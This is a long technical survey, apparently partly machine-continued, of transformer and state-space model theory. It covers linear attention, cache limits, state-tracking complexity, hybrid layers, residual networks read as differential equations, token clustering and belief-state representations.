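In the earlier example, this changes the last token's weights from 2, 1 and 3 to 0.5, 0.5 and 3, and its output from (7, 5) to (4, 2). The recurrence, which now halves S before each addition, ends with S = [1.5 1; 0.25 1.5] and gives the same output. Halving S also halves any error in it, so the exponent is now −0.69 per token. Linear attention with a discount that depends on the token is often called gated.

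Dao and Gu call this correspondence structured state space duality. The same function can be computed as a recurrence or as attention. The recurrence takes time proportional to the length of the text, while the attention form takes time proportional to its square but consists of large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. Their algorithm cuts the text into chunks, uses the attention form inside each chunk, and passes a state from one chunk to the next. It ran two to eight times faster than Mamba's original method and became the core of Mamba-2. On sequences of 16,000 tokens, it was six times faster than a highly optimised implementation of softmax attention. However, discounting the whole state by a single number aₜ makes each layer slightly less expressive than Mamba's, which can discount each entry at a different rate.

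They also prove that a state-space model with N numbers in its state can produce a weight matrix M exactly when every rectangular block on or below the diagonal of M has a rank of at most N. The rank of a block is the largest number of linearly independent rows in it. It can't exceed N because earlier inputs affect later outputs only through the N numbers in h.

### Where softmax attention departs

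Dao and Gu's title is broader than their theorem, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the connections "only relate to certain flavors of attention". Softmax attention fails the rank condition. For example, if the queries are the numbers 0, 1 and 2 and the keys are the same, their products form a matrix of rank one, since every row is a multiple of (0, 1, 2). Exponentiating the products gives the rows (1, 1, 1), (1, e, e²) and (1, e², e⁴), which are linearly independent. More distinct queries and keys give still higher ranks, so no fixed N is large enough. Softmax also divides each row by its sum, but this doesn't change the rank and a running total can handle it, so the obstacle is the exponential.

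Katharopoulos and colleagues reach the same conclusion through the function φ. To reproduce softmax exactly, the dot product φ(q) · φ(k) would have to equal the exponential of q · k, and that exponential is an endless sum:

e^(q·k) = 1 + (q · k) + (q · k)²/2 + (q · k)³/6 + …

Each power needs its own entries in φ. If each key has 64 numbers, the squared term alone needs 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, one for each pair of numbers. The matrix S would then hold 262,144 numbers, as many as the cache holds after 2,048 tokens. The cubed term needs 64 times as many entries as the squared term, and the series is infinite.

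Cutting the series short loses information that a later query might need. Suppose the keys are single numbers and the layer records only their count, sum and sum of squares. The keys 0, 3, 5 and 6 leave the same record as 1, 2, 4 and 7, with a count of 4, a sum of 14 and a sum of squares of 70. Yet for a query of 1, the exponentials add up to about 573 for the first set and 1,161 for the second. Adding the sum of cubes to the record would distinguish these two histories, but other histories would still share a record. An exact recurrence for a softmax head that accepts arbitrary vectors must keep every distinct key and the values that go with it.

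Katharopoulos and colleagues write that their recurrence covers any transformer, "in theory even the ones using softmax attention". For softmax attention, this is true only if the recurrence has an infinite matrix or, as in Pakniyat's proof, a state that grows. A complete model can store less only because it can rebuild its cache from the text.

### Forcing the cache to a fixed size

In 2024, Oren and colleagues tested a cache limited to a set number of rows, one per token. Once the cache is full, their method deletes the row with the lowest attention weight from the newest token, averaged over the layer's heads. They applied it without retraining to models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters and contexts of 4,096 tokens.

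The number of rows needed depended on the task. For predicting the text of books, 512 rows brought the models within 0.4 points of the full cache on perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Summarization needed between 512 and 1,024 rows to come within one point of the full cache on a standard score. Answering questions about details in scientific papers took 2,048 rows, half the cache. For story writing, GPT-4 rated the full model's story better in 47% of comparisons with a 256-row cache, 19% with 512 rows and 6% with 1,024. A 512-row cache took up 0.28 gigabytes instead of 2.18, which let one processor handle more texts at once and raised its output 4.8-fold.

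Oren and colleagues conclude that pretrained transformers often behave like recurrent networks with bounded memory. The evidence is strongest for predicting the text of books and for summarising, where a rough record of the past is often good enough. Looking up a detail is harder because the method has to decide what to delete before the question arrives. Later deletion tests by Qasim and colleagues showed that the wording of the output usually changes even when the scores hold up.

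### Copying and recall

The limitation of a fixed-size state is clearest in copying, where a model reads a random string and must repeat it. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) proves a limit for every model with a fixed amount of memory, whatever its update rule. A model with b bits of memory can be in at most 2^b different states when the string ends, and each state leads to one answer. A random string of 100 letters contains about 470 bits, so a model with 460 bits of memory can copy at most about one such string in a thousand.

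They also construct a transformer with two blocks that copies by lookup. It finds where the last n letters occurred earlier in the string and outputs the letter that came next. This fails only if some run of n letters appears twice in the string. For 1,000 random letters and n = 8, the chance of such a repeat is less than five in a million. The counting argument also applies to the transformer, but its cache grows with the string and so always has enough room.

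In training, the difference between the designs was larger than the theorem requires. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters on strings of up to 300 letters, and the transformers needed a hundredth as many examples. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer, while the transformers' declined gradually. Lack of storage can't explain this, because the researchers estimate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The Mamba models evidently did not learn to encode the string in their state in a way that worked at new lengths.

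Jelassi and colleagues also gave pretrained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. Pythia transformers clearly beat Mamba models of similar size, even though Mamba was better at predicting ordinary text. A score averaged over all tokens can hide weak recall, because only some tokens depend on an exact detail from much earlier in the text.

### Tracking a changing state

One might expect recurrent designs to do better when a text describes a series of changes and the model must work out the result. In the shell game, for example, someone swaps five cups in pairs and asks where the ball is. The answer depends on the order of the swaps. If the ball starts in position 1, swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2 and then those in positions 2 and 3 moves it to position 3, but the reverse order moves it to position 2.

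Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, prove that S4 and Mamba have much the same difficulty with this problem as transformers. Mamba's matrices Aₜ are diagonal, so each one only rescales the entries of the state separately. Multiplying many such matrices gives the same result in any order and takes only ordinary multiplications, which can run in parallel. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, so its products are powers of that matrix, which are also easy to compute in parallel.

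The proof places both designs in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable at every input length by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially. These circuits can use threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. Earlier work had placed transformers in the same class. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits may grow deeper logarithmically with input length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as most experts believe, no transformer, S4 or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can track the cups through sequences of every length. Such a model may still succeed on sequences up to some particular length.

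Merrill and colleagues tested this in 2024 with three sets of 60 operations. The models read a sequence of operations and had to give the combined result after each one. Order makes no difference in the easiest set, addition modulo 60, but it matters in the other two, one of which consists of rearrangements of five objects. A classical recurrent network with one layer learned all three sets at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew longer on the two sets where order matters. One of these two problems is in TC⁰, so the complexity argument does not fully explain the failure. The transformers needed at least as many layers as the two state-space models, and often more.

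Two other papers describe these limits more precisely. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) finds that state-space models and transformers can solve overlapping but different sets of problems in TC⁰. State-space models easily handle a "flip-flop", a stored bit that some inputs overwrite and others leave alone, which transformers are known to handle poorly. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) proves that a single diagonal layer with finite precision can't track any group of reversible operations in which order matters, even if its matrices depend on the input and contain complex numbers. Adding layers makes more of these problems solvable in principle, but the models often failed to learn the solutions.

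So a layer can have a state in the technical sense and still be unable to keep track of the state of the world. What counts is how each token is able to transform it. Merrill and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small change to S4, allowing a full matrix that depends on the current token, lets one layer track the cups. DeltaNet, a variant of linear attention, gets a similar benefit at a lower cost. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use a version called Gated DeltaNet, whose rule is

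Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − 2βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + vₜ kₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, k has length one, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the token. When α is close to 1 and β is 0.5, the bracket erases whatever S stored under the key before the new value is added, whereas linear attention would add the new value to the old one. As β approaches 1, the bracket instead reverses the sign of the stored content. For the key (1, −1)/√2, the bracket then approaches the matrix [0 1; 1 0], which swaps two entries of the state.

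The factor 2 makes the swap possible, because without it the bracket can shrink the content stored under a key but never reverse it. Merrill and colleagues report that the recurrent layers in Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 omit this factor. With or without the factor, the bracket can't lengthen any vector, and α shrinks what remains. Two copies of S that receive the same keys, values and gates therefore move closer together at every step. If a model built from these layers is sensitive to small changes, the sensitivity must come from how it computes the keys, values and gates or how it chooses its tokens.

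### Is the conjecture still open?

The limit on transformers holds only if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, and events in 2026 have made it less safe to assume that old problems in complexity theory will stay open. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) called proving that some explicit problem needs more than polynomial size in TC⁰ "a central open problem". As of October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists 40 groups of computer science results produced by OpenAI's internal model, has no heading for a separation of the two classes.

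Anthropic released a proof in November that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about computing polynomials with additions and multiplications. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which concern computation with bits. TC⁰ and NC¹ are traditional classes, so the conjecture that they differ appears to be still open, and the theoretical limit on state tracking remains conditional.

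### Generated tokens as recurrence

These limits apply to a single pass through the network, in which information can only move up through the blocks. A model that writes tokens before it answers can exceed them, because each generated token re-enters at layer 0 and passes through all the blocks again. The longest chain of dependent computations therefore grows with the text. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this feedback as sending signals from the deep layers back to the shallow ones.

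In the shell game, a model could write down the positions of all five cups after every swap. Each new line then depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so producing it takes a fixed amount of work no matter how many swaps came before. The latest line is the state of the game, and the model only needs ordinary attention to retrieve it.

Extra tokens don't help in this way unless the model generates them. Merrill and colleagues (2026) cite a theorem that transformers of fixed depth, given blank padding tokens after the input, recognise exactly the problems in a standard version of TC⁰. The blank tokens give the model more positions to compute with in parallel, but they carry no information from the last block back to the first.

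The feedback channel is narrow because one token can carry far less information than the hidden vector that produced it. But a model doesn't always need the channel. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* points out that transformers can reread their whole input, so they often turn a tracking problem into a search for the relevant passage. If a story says that Anna moved to Lisbon and she never moves again, the model can determine where she lives by finding that one sentence, regardless of the order of the others.

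The same paper states that state-space models with linear updates are no more expressive than an ordinary transformer. This holds for S4 and Mamba but not for DeltaNet with the factor 2, whose updates are also linear in the state.

### Mixing the two kinds of layer

Since attention is good at recall and some recurrent layers are good at tracking, several developers now combine them. Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. Merrill and colleagues compared it with Olmo 3, which the institute trained in nearly the same way. Olmo Hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49% fewer training tokens. After the second stage of training, it led in all five areas of the institute's main test suite but was slightly behind on two of four held-out tests.

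Olmo 3 mixes full-attention layers with sliding-window layers, in which a token can attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. In the hybrid, recurrent layers replaced the sliding-window layers, so part of its advantage on long texts may come from removing the window. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens against 70.9 for Olmo 3, but it also used a different method of adapting to long texts. When both models used the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so the change of method accounts for more than half of the gain. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher.

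Merrill and colleagues also prove that a hybrid can solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. Their example is a short program with a long list of bits and five variables that point to places in the list. The program swaps the variables many times, then returns the bit that the first one points to. A recurrent layer can track the swaps but can't store an arbitrarily long list, while attention can look up the bit but, if the conjecture holds, can't track arbitrarily many swaps. One recurrent stage and one attention stage are enough, in either order. In tests with small trained models, the hybrid stayed accurate as the lists and swap sequences grew, while the other two designs became less accurate.

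Hybrids can also solve some problems with fewer intermediate reasoning tokens than a transformer, as *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves. The proof uses standard attention for the transformer and a restricted, gated form for the hybrid, so the two models are not otherwise identical.

A hybrid's state has a fixed-size part and a part that grows with the text. Each Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 550,000 numbers, however long the text is. From the dimensions Merrill and colleagues give for Olmo 3, a full-attention layer stores 67 million numbers at 32,000 tokens if groups of heads share their keys and values, and 268 million if they don't. In a group of three recurrent layers and one attention layer, the attention layer would then hold at least 97% of the state at that length, and its share would keep rising as the text gets longer.

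In a pure transformer with a sliding cache, what comes next depends only on a finite stretch of recent text. The recurrent part removes this cutoff, because its matrix still contains a trace of the first token after a million others, multiplied by every α since. The trace may be far too faint to affect the output, but how quickly it fades depends on the learned gates and the input text, and the window length puts no bound on it.

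## Theory of depth: residual layers as time steps

The recurrences of linear attention and state-space models advance through the text one token at a time. Within a single forward pass, each block is a time step that replaces a hidden vector x with x + F(x). Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically, has the same form. Mathematicians have used this resemblance to prove theorems about very deep networks, including some about where the hidden vectors end up, but real transformers meet few of the theorems' conditions.

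### When a step follows a curve

In the equation dx/dt = −3x, x shrinks at a rate of three times its current value. Starting from 1, the exact solution falls to e⁻³, or about 0.0498, at time 1. Euler's method approximates the solution curve with short straight lines. It computes the slope at the current point, follows it for a time h, and repeats, so each step replaces x with x + h(−3x).

| Steps to reach time 1 | Step size h | Result at time 1 |
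|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0282 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0476 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0496 |

When the steps are small, taking ten times as many cuts the error to about a tenth. A step of 1 makes the method overshoot zero, and its next values are 4 and −8, while the true solution keeps shrinking.

A residual block is an Euler step with h = 1, so a block with F(x) = −3x behaves like the first row. Other blocks can still approximate the differential equation without a small h, because training can make F itself small. The approximation is close when F stays almost the same over the distance one update covers, but here F changes from −3 at x = 1 to 6 at x = −2.

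Large steps can also produce paths that no differential equation of this kind allows. Two solutions in one dimension never cross, because if they met, they would follow the same path from then on. The block above sends 1 to −2 and 2 to −4, which reverses their order. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) shows such crossings in trained networks with 300 layers. A network that learned the function x²/2 had smooth paths, while one that learned −x²/2 had jagged paths that crossed.

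### Conditions for convergence

A neural ordinary differential equation replaces the stack of blocks with a continuous rule dx/ds = F(x, s), where s runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. Sander and colleagues compare it with a residual network of N blocks that multiplies every update by 1/N. For the two to match closely, the steps must be small and F must change smoothly from block to block.

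Their counterexample has a single weight θ per block, which alternates between 1 and −1, and an update of θ²/N. Every update equals 1/N, so the N blocks together move x by exactly 1. The matching differential equation also requires weights between the layers. If these are filled in by linear interpolation, θ passes through zero between each pair of layers and the average of θ² is 1/3, so the equation moves x by only 1/3, however many layers there are. Interpolating the updates instead of the weights would give the right answer here. A network with finitely many layers therefore doesn't determine a unique differential equation, and adding layers doesn't always correct a poor choice.

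Sander and colleagues also prove that, for linear blocks F(x) = θx, gradient descent preserves the smoothness of the weights across blocks if neighbouring blocks start with weights that differ by at most a constant divided by N and the initial training error is small enough. Neighbouring blocks receive similar vectors and gradients, so training changes them in similar ways. As N grows, the trained network approaches a differential equation with an error proportional to 1/N.

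They tested the small-step condition by running image-recognition networks backwards. If the steps are small, subtracting the update computed at the later vector should nearly recover the earlier vector. Training a standard 101-layer network with vectors recovered this way failed, even though they used the method in only one stage of 23 blocks. The method worked for fine-tuning a network with 100 blocks per stage that had started with shared weights. Twenty-three blocks is about the depth of a small language model, but results from image networks may not carry over to language models.

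Smooth weights are an unnatural requirement, since developers normally initialise every block independently at random. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proves that a limit exists anyway. Suppose each of 100 blocks moves x up or down by 1/100 at random. The moves mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.1. With 10,000 blocks and moves of 1/10,000 it is about 0.01. The randomness averages out, and what remains is an equation driven by the average update over the distribution of weights. Neighbouring blocks can then be completely different, provided that the distribution from which their weights come changes smoothly with depth. After a fixed number of training steps, the error is at most of the order of

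1/L + 1/√(LM)

where L is the number of blocks and M is the number of neurons or attention heads in each.

This depends on the size of the updates. If each of L blocks moves x at random by 1/√L, the total movement is typically about 1 at any depth. With 100 blocks, for example, each update has size 0.1. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) studies this case, where the limit is a stochastic differential equation. Chizat reports that experiments by others suggest the 1/√L scale can be worse in practice, and that transformers with updates of order 1/L can perform optimally in large-scale language modelling.

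### Limits for transformers

Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*, extend this approach to a transformer trained with AdamW, the optimiser that most developers of language models use. The hidden vectors approach the solution of a system of differential equations, one for each token, with an error of the order of

1/L + 1/(L^(1/3) √H)

where H is the number of heads. The second term falls slowly, since eight times as many layers only halve it. The bound doesn't get worse with longer texts, which is unusual for a guarantee that covers every possible input. But the model contains only attention, with no MLPs, normalisation or causal mask, and it divides each update by the number of layers and heads.

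*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) considers transformers with causal masks and states that they approach a single limit as depth grows only if their weights, as a function of relative depth, approach one fixed curve. Otherwise each network still stays close to its own differential equation, but these equations need not resemble one another.

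Some papers assume that all layers are identical and take small steps. For example, *Flowing Through Layers* (Fein-Ashley, 2025) states that transformer layers converge to a differential equation, but its theorem uses the same function F in every layer and multiplies it by 1/N. That makes it the textbook theorem about Euler's method, which doesn't apply to a model whose blocks have different weights and take full steps.

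These theorems all concern networks of increasing depth, whereas a trained model has a fixed depth. They make a continuous description plausible for some designs. Whether it fits a particular model depends on how large the model's updates are and how much they vary between blocks, and researchers have to measure both.

### Tokens as attracting particles

If we accept the continuous description, we can ask where the hidden vectors go. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat tokens as particles that move through depth. Normalisation gives each vector a length of one, which puts it on the surface of a sphere. In the simplest version, the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, and token i moves according to

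dxᵢ/dt = P(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ)

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, proportional to the exponential of β(xᵢ · xⱼ), and β controls how strongly attention favours similar tokens. P removes the part of the pull that points straight outwards or inwards, which keeps the token on the sphere.

Every token therefore moves towards a weighted average of all the others, with nearby tokens weighted most heavily. Two tokens at right angles approach each other at a rate of 2/(e^β + 1) radians per unit of time. The rate is 0.54 when β is 1 and about 0.00025 when β is 9, which is some 2,200 times slower.

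In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends with all tokens at a single point, for any β of zero or more. The proof is short if all tokens start in the same half of the sphere. The token farthest from that half's pole can't be pulled farther away, because all the others are at least as close to the pole, and as long as the tokens differ, it is pulled closer. The tokens must therefore draw together. Geshkovski and colleagues note that randomly placed tokens always share a half when there are no more tokens than dimensions. By a formula they quote, this is still practically certain for 1,024 random tokens in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions.

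If a complete collapse gave every position the same final vector, a language model would predict the same next token after "The" as after "The cat sat on the". In GPT-style models, each position's vector produces its own set of probabilities, so clusters would mean that the model makes similar predictions at different positions. Each prediction could still be spread over many candidates, which doesn't fit Geshkovski and colleagues' suggestion that clustering reflects a small number of possible next tokens.

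### Clusters that last

The collapse can take extremely long. In simulations, tokens first gather quickly into a few clusters, which then merge one pair at a time. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, prove that such clusters persist if the tokens start in small, well-separated groups. The groups hold together at least until time

(ε/n) e^((1 − α)β)

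where n is the number of tokens, ε measures the size of the groups, and α is the largest dot product between tokens in different groups. For groups nearly at right angles, α is close to 0, and increasing β by one multiplies this time by almost 2.7. In an example with five tokens on a circle and β = 4, two clusters had formed by time 9 and were still in place at time 356.

Physicists call such a state metastable because it lasts a long time before changing. If one block counts as one unit of time, as the derivation from x + F(x) suggests, a model with a few dozen blocks might form clusters but would stop long before they merged. The intermediate clusters would then matter more than the single point they would eventually merge into, even though that point is the attractor.

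The theorem doesn't explain how the groups arise. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (2024) shows clusters forming from an almost even spread in the limit of many tokens, and *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (2025) follows the successive phases in a similar limit. According to *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024), the clusters in the first result have not been proved tight enough for the persistence theorem to apply. As of 2024, there was therefore no complete proof that a random start leads to long-lived clusters.

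### What the model leaves out

The basic particle model has one attention head, no MLP, and the same weights at every depth. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering* calls similar assumptions "still far from realistic". *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (2026) says that MLPs entered this kind of analysis "only very recently". MLPs can move each token separately, so they might pull a cluster apart.

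The model also normalises the token vector itself, whereas GPT-2 normalises only the copy that each block reads, so its residual stream can keep growing. If a vector has become ten times longer, an update of the same length turns it only about a tenth as far. Later blocks would then act as shorter time steps than earlier ones, which would slow any clustering further.

Geshkovski and colleagues support their model with a trained network, ALBERT XLarge v2, in which tokens from one Wikipedia paragraph became more alike over 24 layers. ALBERT is a favourable case because it reuses its weights in every layer and has no causal mask.

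### Clustering under a causal mask

Under a causal mask, later tokens don't affect earlier ones, so Karagodin and colleagues can analyse the tokens one at a time. If the value matrix V is the identity, the first token is pulled only towards its own position, so it stays still. The second token moves towards the first, the third moves towards both, and for almost all starting positions, every token converges to the first token's position. This result holds for any β and any fixed query and key matrices, so it is more general than the result without a mask.

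For other value matrices, the tokens' behavior depends on the largest eigenvalue of V. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Karagodin and colleagues conjecture that if V has distinct positive eigenvalues, every token ends at one of two opposite points, given by the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue is negative, tokens repel one another and spread into clouds. Some heads in ALBERT have a negative largest eigenvalue, so the conjecture does not cover every head even in the model that showed clustering.

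In *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) prove part of the conjecture while allowing the weights to change with depth. Their proof requires V to keep the same eigenvectors at all depths, the query and key matrices to have a special structure, and all the weights to eventually converge. They acknowledge that trained transformers are unlikely to meet these assumptions exactly. Their simulations used 200 layers when the weights changed and 5,000 when the layers shared weights, far more than ordinary language models have.

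They also show how changing weights can prevent clustering. In their toy equation

dx/dt = (1 − x²)(x − r)

x behaves like a ball on a hill with its top at r. If r stays fixed, the ball rolls to 1 or to −1 unless it starts exactly at the top. If r moves back and forth quickly enough, the slope under the ball keeps reversing, and the ball can remain trapped in between. Nothing guarantees that the weights of a trained model change slowly enough to rule this out.

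### Equilibria that do not collapse

Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that normalisation can affect collapse, though other researchers had suspected it had no effect. They model discrete layers instead of continuous time, and measure collapse by the rank of the matrix of token vectors. If the rank is one, all the vectors lie along a single line.

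Tokens converge exponentially to a common vector if there is no normalisation, the products of the value matrices stay bounded, and the attention mask is fixed and lets information from at least one token eventually reach all the others. The causal mask meets this last condition because every later token can attend to the first. Sliding-window attention can meet it too, but information may need many layers to travel the length of the text, so the guaranteed rate of convergence is lower. Adding normalisation doesn't prevent convergence if the value matrices are orthogonal, meaning that they only rotate or reflect vectors, and the tokens start at angles of no more than 90 degrees to one another.

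With other value matrices, normalised attention can have equilibria of every rank from one to full. Consider two tokens in two dimensions, with a value matrix that maps (p, q) to (p, p + q). The second token's attention weights are 1/3 on the first token and 2/3 on itself. The first token can rest at (0, 1), because the matrix leaves that vector unchanged. If the second is at (−0.5, −0.866), the weighted average is (−0.333, −0.244), the matrix maps this to (−0.333, −0.577), and normalisation returns it to (−0.5, −0.866). The second token therefore stays well away from the first. This equilibrium is an attractor, since the second token returns to it after a small push. If the second token starts at (1, 0) instead, it drifts to (0, 1) and the two tokens collapse.

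Wu and colleagues prove that suitable value matrices prevent complete collapse for a broad class of inputs. This is compatible with the particle theorems, which fix the value matrix V in advance or restrict its eigenvalues. In both lines of work the outcome depends on V, and a trained model has a different V in every head of every layer. Wu and colleagues study attention with normalisation but leave out the MLP and the skip connection (the "x +" in x + F(x)), so their result does not establish what a full transformer does.

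### A short trip through changing layers

An attractor is where a system ends up if the same rule applies for long enough. Suppose instead that a model's odd layers apply x → 0.5x + 1, which has a fixed point at 2, and its even layers apply x → 0.5x + 3, which has a fixed point at 6. A vector that starts at 2 moves to 2, 4, 3, 4.5 and so on, and settles at neither fixed point. But the gap between any two trajectories halves at every layer, so inputs 8 apart are about 0.002 apart after twelve layers. Contraction over a stated number of layers is therefore still meaningful when no single point attracts the vectors.

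The finite-time version of a Lyapunov exponent is

(1/L) ln(gap after L layers / gap before)

An exponent computed over a finite number of layers depends heavily on which layers a researcher includes, unlike the long-run exponent. If each of a model's first six layers doubles the gap between two hidden states and each of the remaining six halves it, the exponent is 0.69 for the first half of the model and 0 for the whole.

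The sign of the exponent also depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose two vectors of length 10 start 1 apart and end with a length of 100 and a gap of 5. The gap has grown fivefold, which gives a positive exponent, but it has halved relative to the length of the vectors, which gives a negative one. The relative gap is often the more relevant measure because each block reads a normalised copy of the vector. A claim that depth is "chaotic" or "stable" is hard to interpret unless it specifies the layers, the starting inputs and the measure of distance.

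### Where depth could be random

A forward pass contains no random draws. The full state at a given depth consists of the layer number and the vectors at all positions up to the one of interest, and it determines the vectors at those positions in the next layer.

A hidden-state trajectory can look random when a researcher follows only one position. In "the river bank" and "the savings bank", the word "bank" starts with the same vector at layer 0, assuming that each word is one token. After the first block the two vectors differ, because attention has mixed in different neighbours. Someone who saw only the vectors for "bank" would see the same starting point lead to two different paths, apparently by chance. A stochastic equation fitted to many such paths can describe how they spread, but its noise term represents differences between texts that the single vector omits. The framework paper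 on causal residual transformers likewise treats its distribution of hidden vectors as a distribution over the data that does not affect the equation of motion.

The stochastic limits for transformers with updates of order 1/√L have a different source of noise, the random initial weights. They describe how the trajectory for one text would vary across many untrained networks. In a trained model the weights are fixed, so any probability distribution over depth trajectories has to come from the choice of inputs. Repeating one input would produce the same trajectory every time, unlike in a truly stochastic process.

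## Training experiments: whether transformers form a compact state

Nothing in a transformer's design forces one hidden vector to summarise the text, but training might still produce such a summary. If it does, a fairly simple rule might predict the next point of a position trajectory. Researchers have searched ordinary transformers for belief states, which are summaries sufficient to predict the whole future. They have also changed transformers' training or memory to encourage a more compact state.

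### Belief states in a known process

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits tokens as it goes. The transformer sees only the tokens. Nobody knows what the ideal summary of an ordinary text would contain, but the researchers can calculate it for these sequences because they know all the probabilities in the hidden Markov model. The ideal summary is the best possible belief about the model's hidden state after the tokens so far. It consists of one probability for each state and is sufficient for predicting every later token.

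Suppose a generator has two states. It emits the token a with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2, and otherwise emits b. After each token it stays where it is with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. An observer who starts with a belief of (0.5, 0.5) sees an a. Multiplying each belief by the probability of an a in that state gives 0.4 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2. The generator may have switched since, so the new belief in state 1 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The general rule is

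new belief = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

Here η is the row of current probabilities, and T(x) is a matrix that gives the probability of emitting token x while moving from any state to any other. The same rule applies at every step and uses only the old belief and the new token, so the belief is a state in the technical sense.

The main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief is a set of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map the 64 numbers of the final-layer vector to the three probabilities, and the mapped vectors reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers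 shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, however, the belief can be computed from the next-token probabilities, so any model that predicts the next token well must encode the belief in some form near its output. A second process, RRXOR, is a harder test. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ. Because the second bit is independent of the first, the model doesn't need the first bit in its output vector when predicting the second, even though it needs the first bit to predict the third.

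An observer of RRXOR can hold 36 different beliefs. Shai and colleagues could not recover them well from any single layer, but they could with a regression on the vectors from all layers together. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the model's representations of them, while differences in next-token probabilities accounted for 31%.

Mess3 is better evidence about shape than RRXOR, because it has infinitely many beliefs and a linear map is unlikely to match them by chance. RRXOR has only 36 beliefs, and the combined vector has far more than 36 numbers, so a regression has much more freedom to fit them. The RRXOR result is stronger evidence that the model keeps the beliefs distinct than that it arranges them in the predicted pattern. It also shows that plots of final-layer vectors can miss part of the state, since the final layer lost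 the information that was useful only for later predictions.

These generators had three to five states and two or three tokens. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the full belief to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a transformer could hold only a compressed version of it.

### What attention can build in one pass

Bayesian updating proceeds one token at a time, whereas attention combines all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer copes with this on Mess3. Its attention output is a weighted sum with one term per token, and each value depends only on that token and its position. The layer can therefore estimate how each token would shift the belief on its own, and add up the shifts:

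belief ≈ π + Σₛ [P(current state | token s) − π]

where π is the belief before any tokens. In the two-state example, the newest a shifts the belief in state 1 by 0.24. An a one place further back shifts it by only 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.192, because the generator has had another chance to switch. The factor 0.8 is an eigenvalue of the matrix of switching probabilities.

| Tokens seen | Exact belief in state 1 | Sum of separate shifts |
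|---|---|---|
| a | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| ab | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| aa | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| aaa | 0.86 | 1.09 |

The last sum is not even a valid probability. Adding the shifts treats every *a* as new evidence, although an observer who has already seen one *a* partly expects the next.

From this formula, Piotrowski and colleagues derived what the trained weights should look like. For Mess3, a token's influence should be multiplied by 1 − 3x at each later position, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. With x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, and the trained model's attention weights fell off at about that rate regardless of which tokens appeared. The hidden vectors after attention formed a fractal that matched the formula but differed from the true beliefs. The MLP then transformed this fractal into the correct one, acting on each position separately. The researchers do not have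 a full mathematical description of this step.

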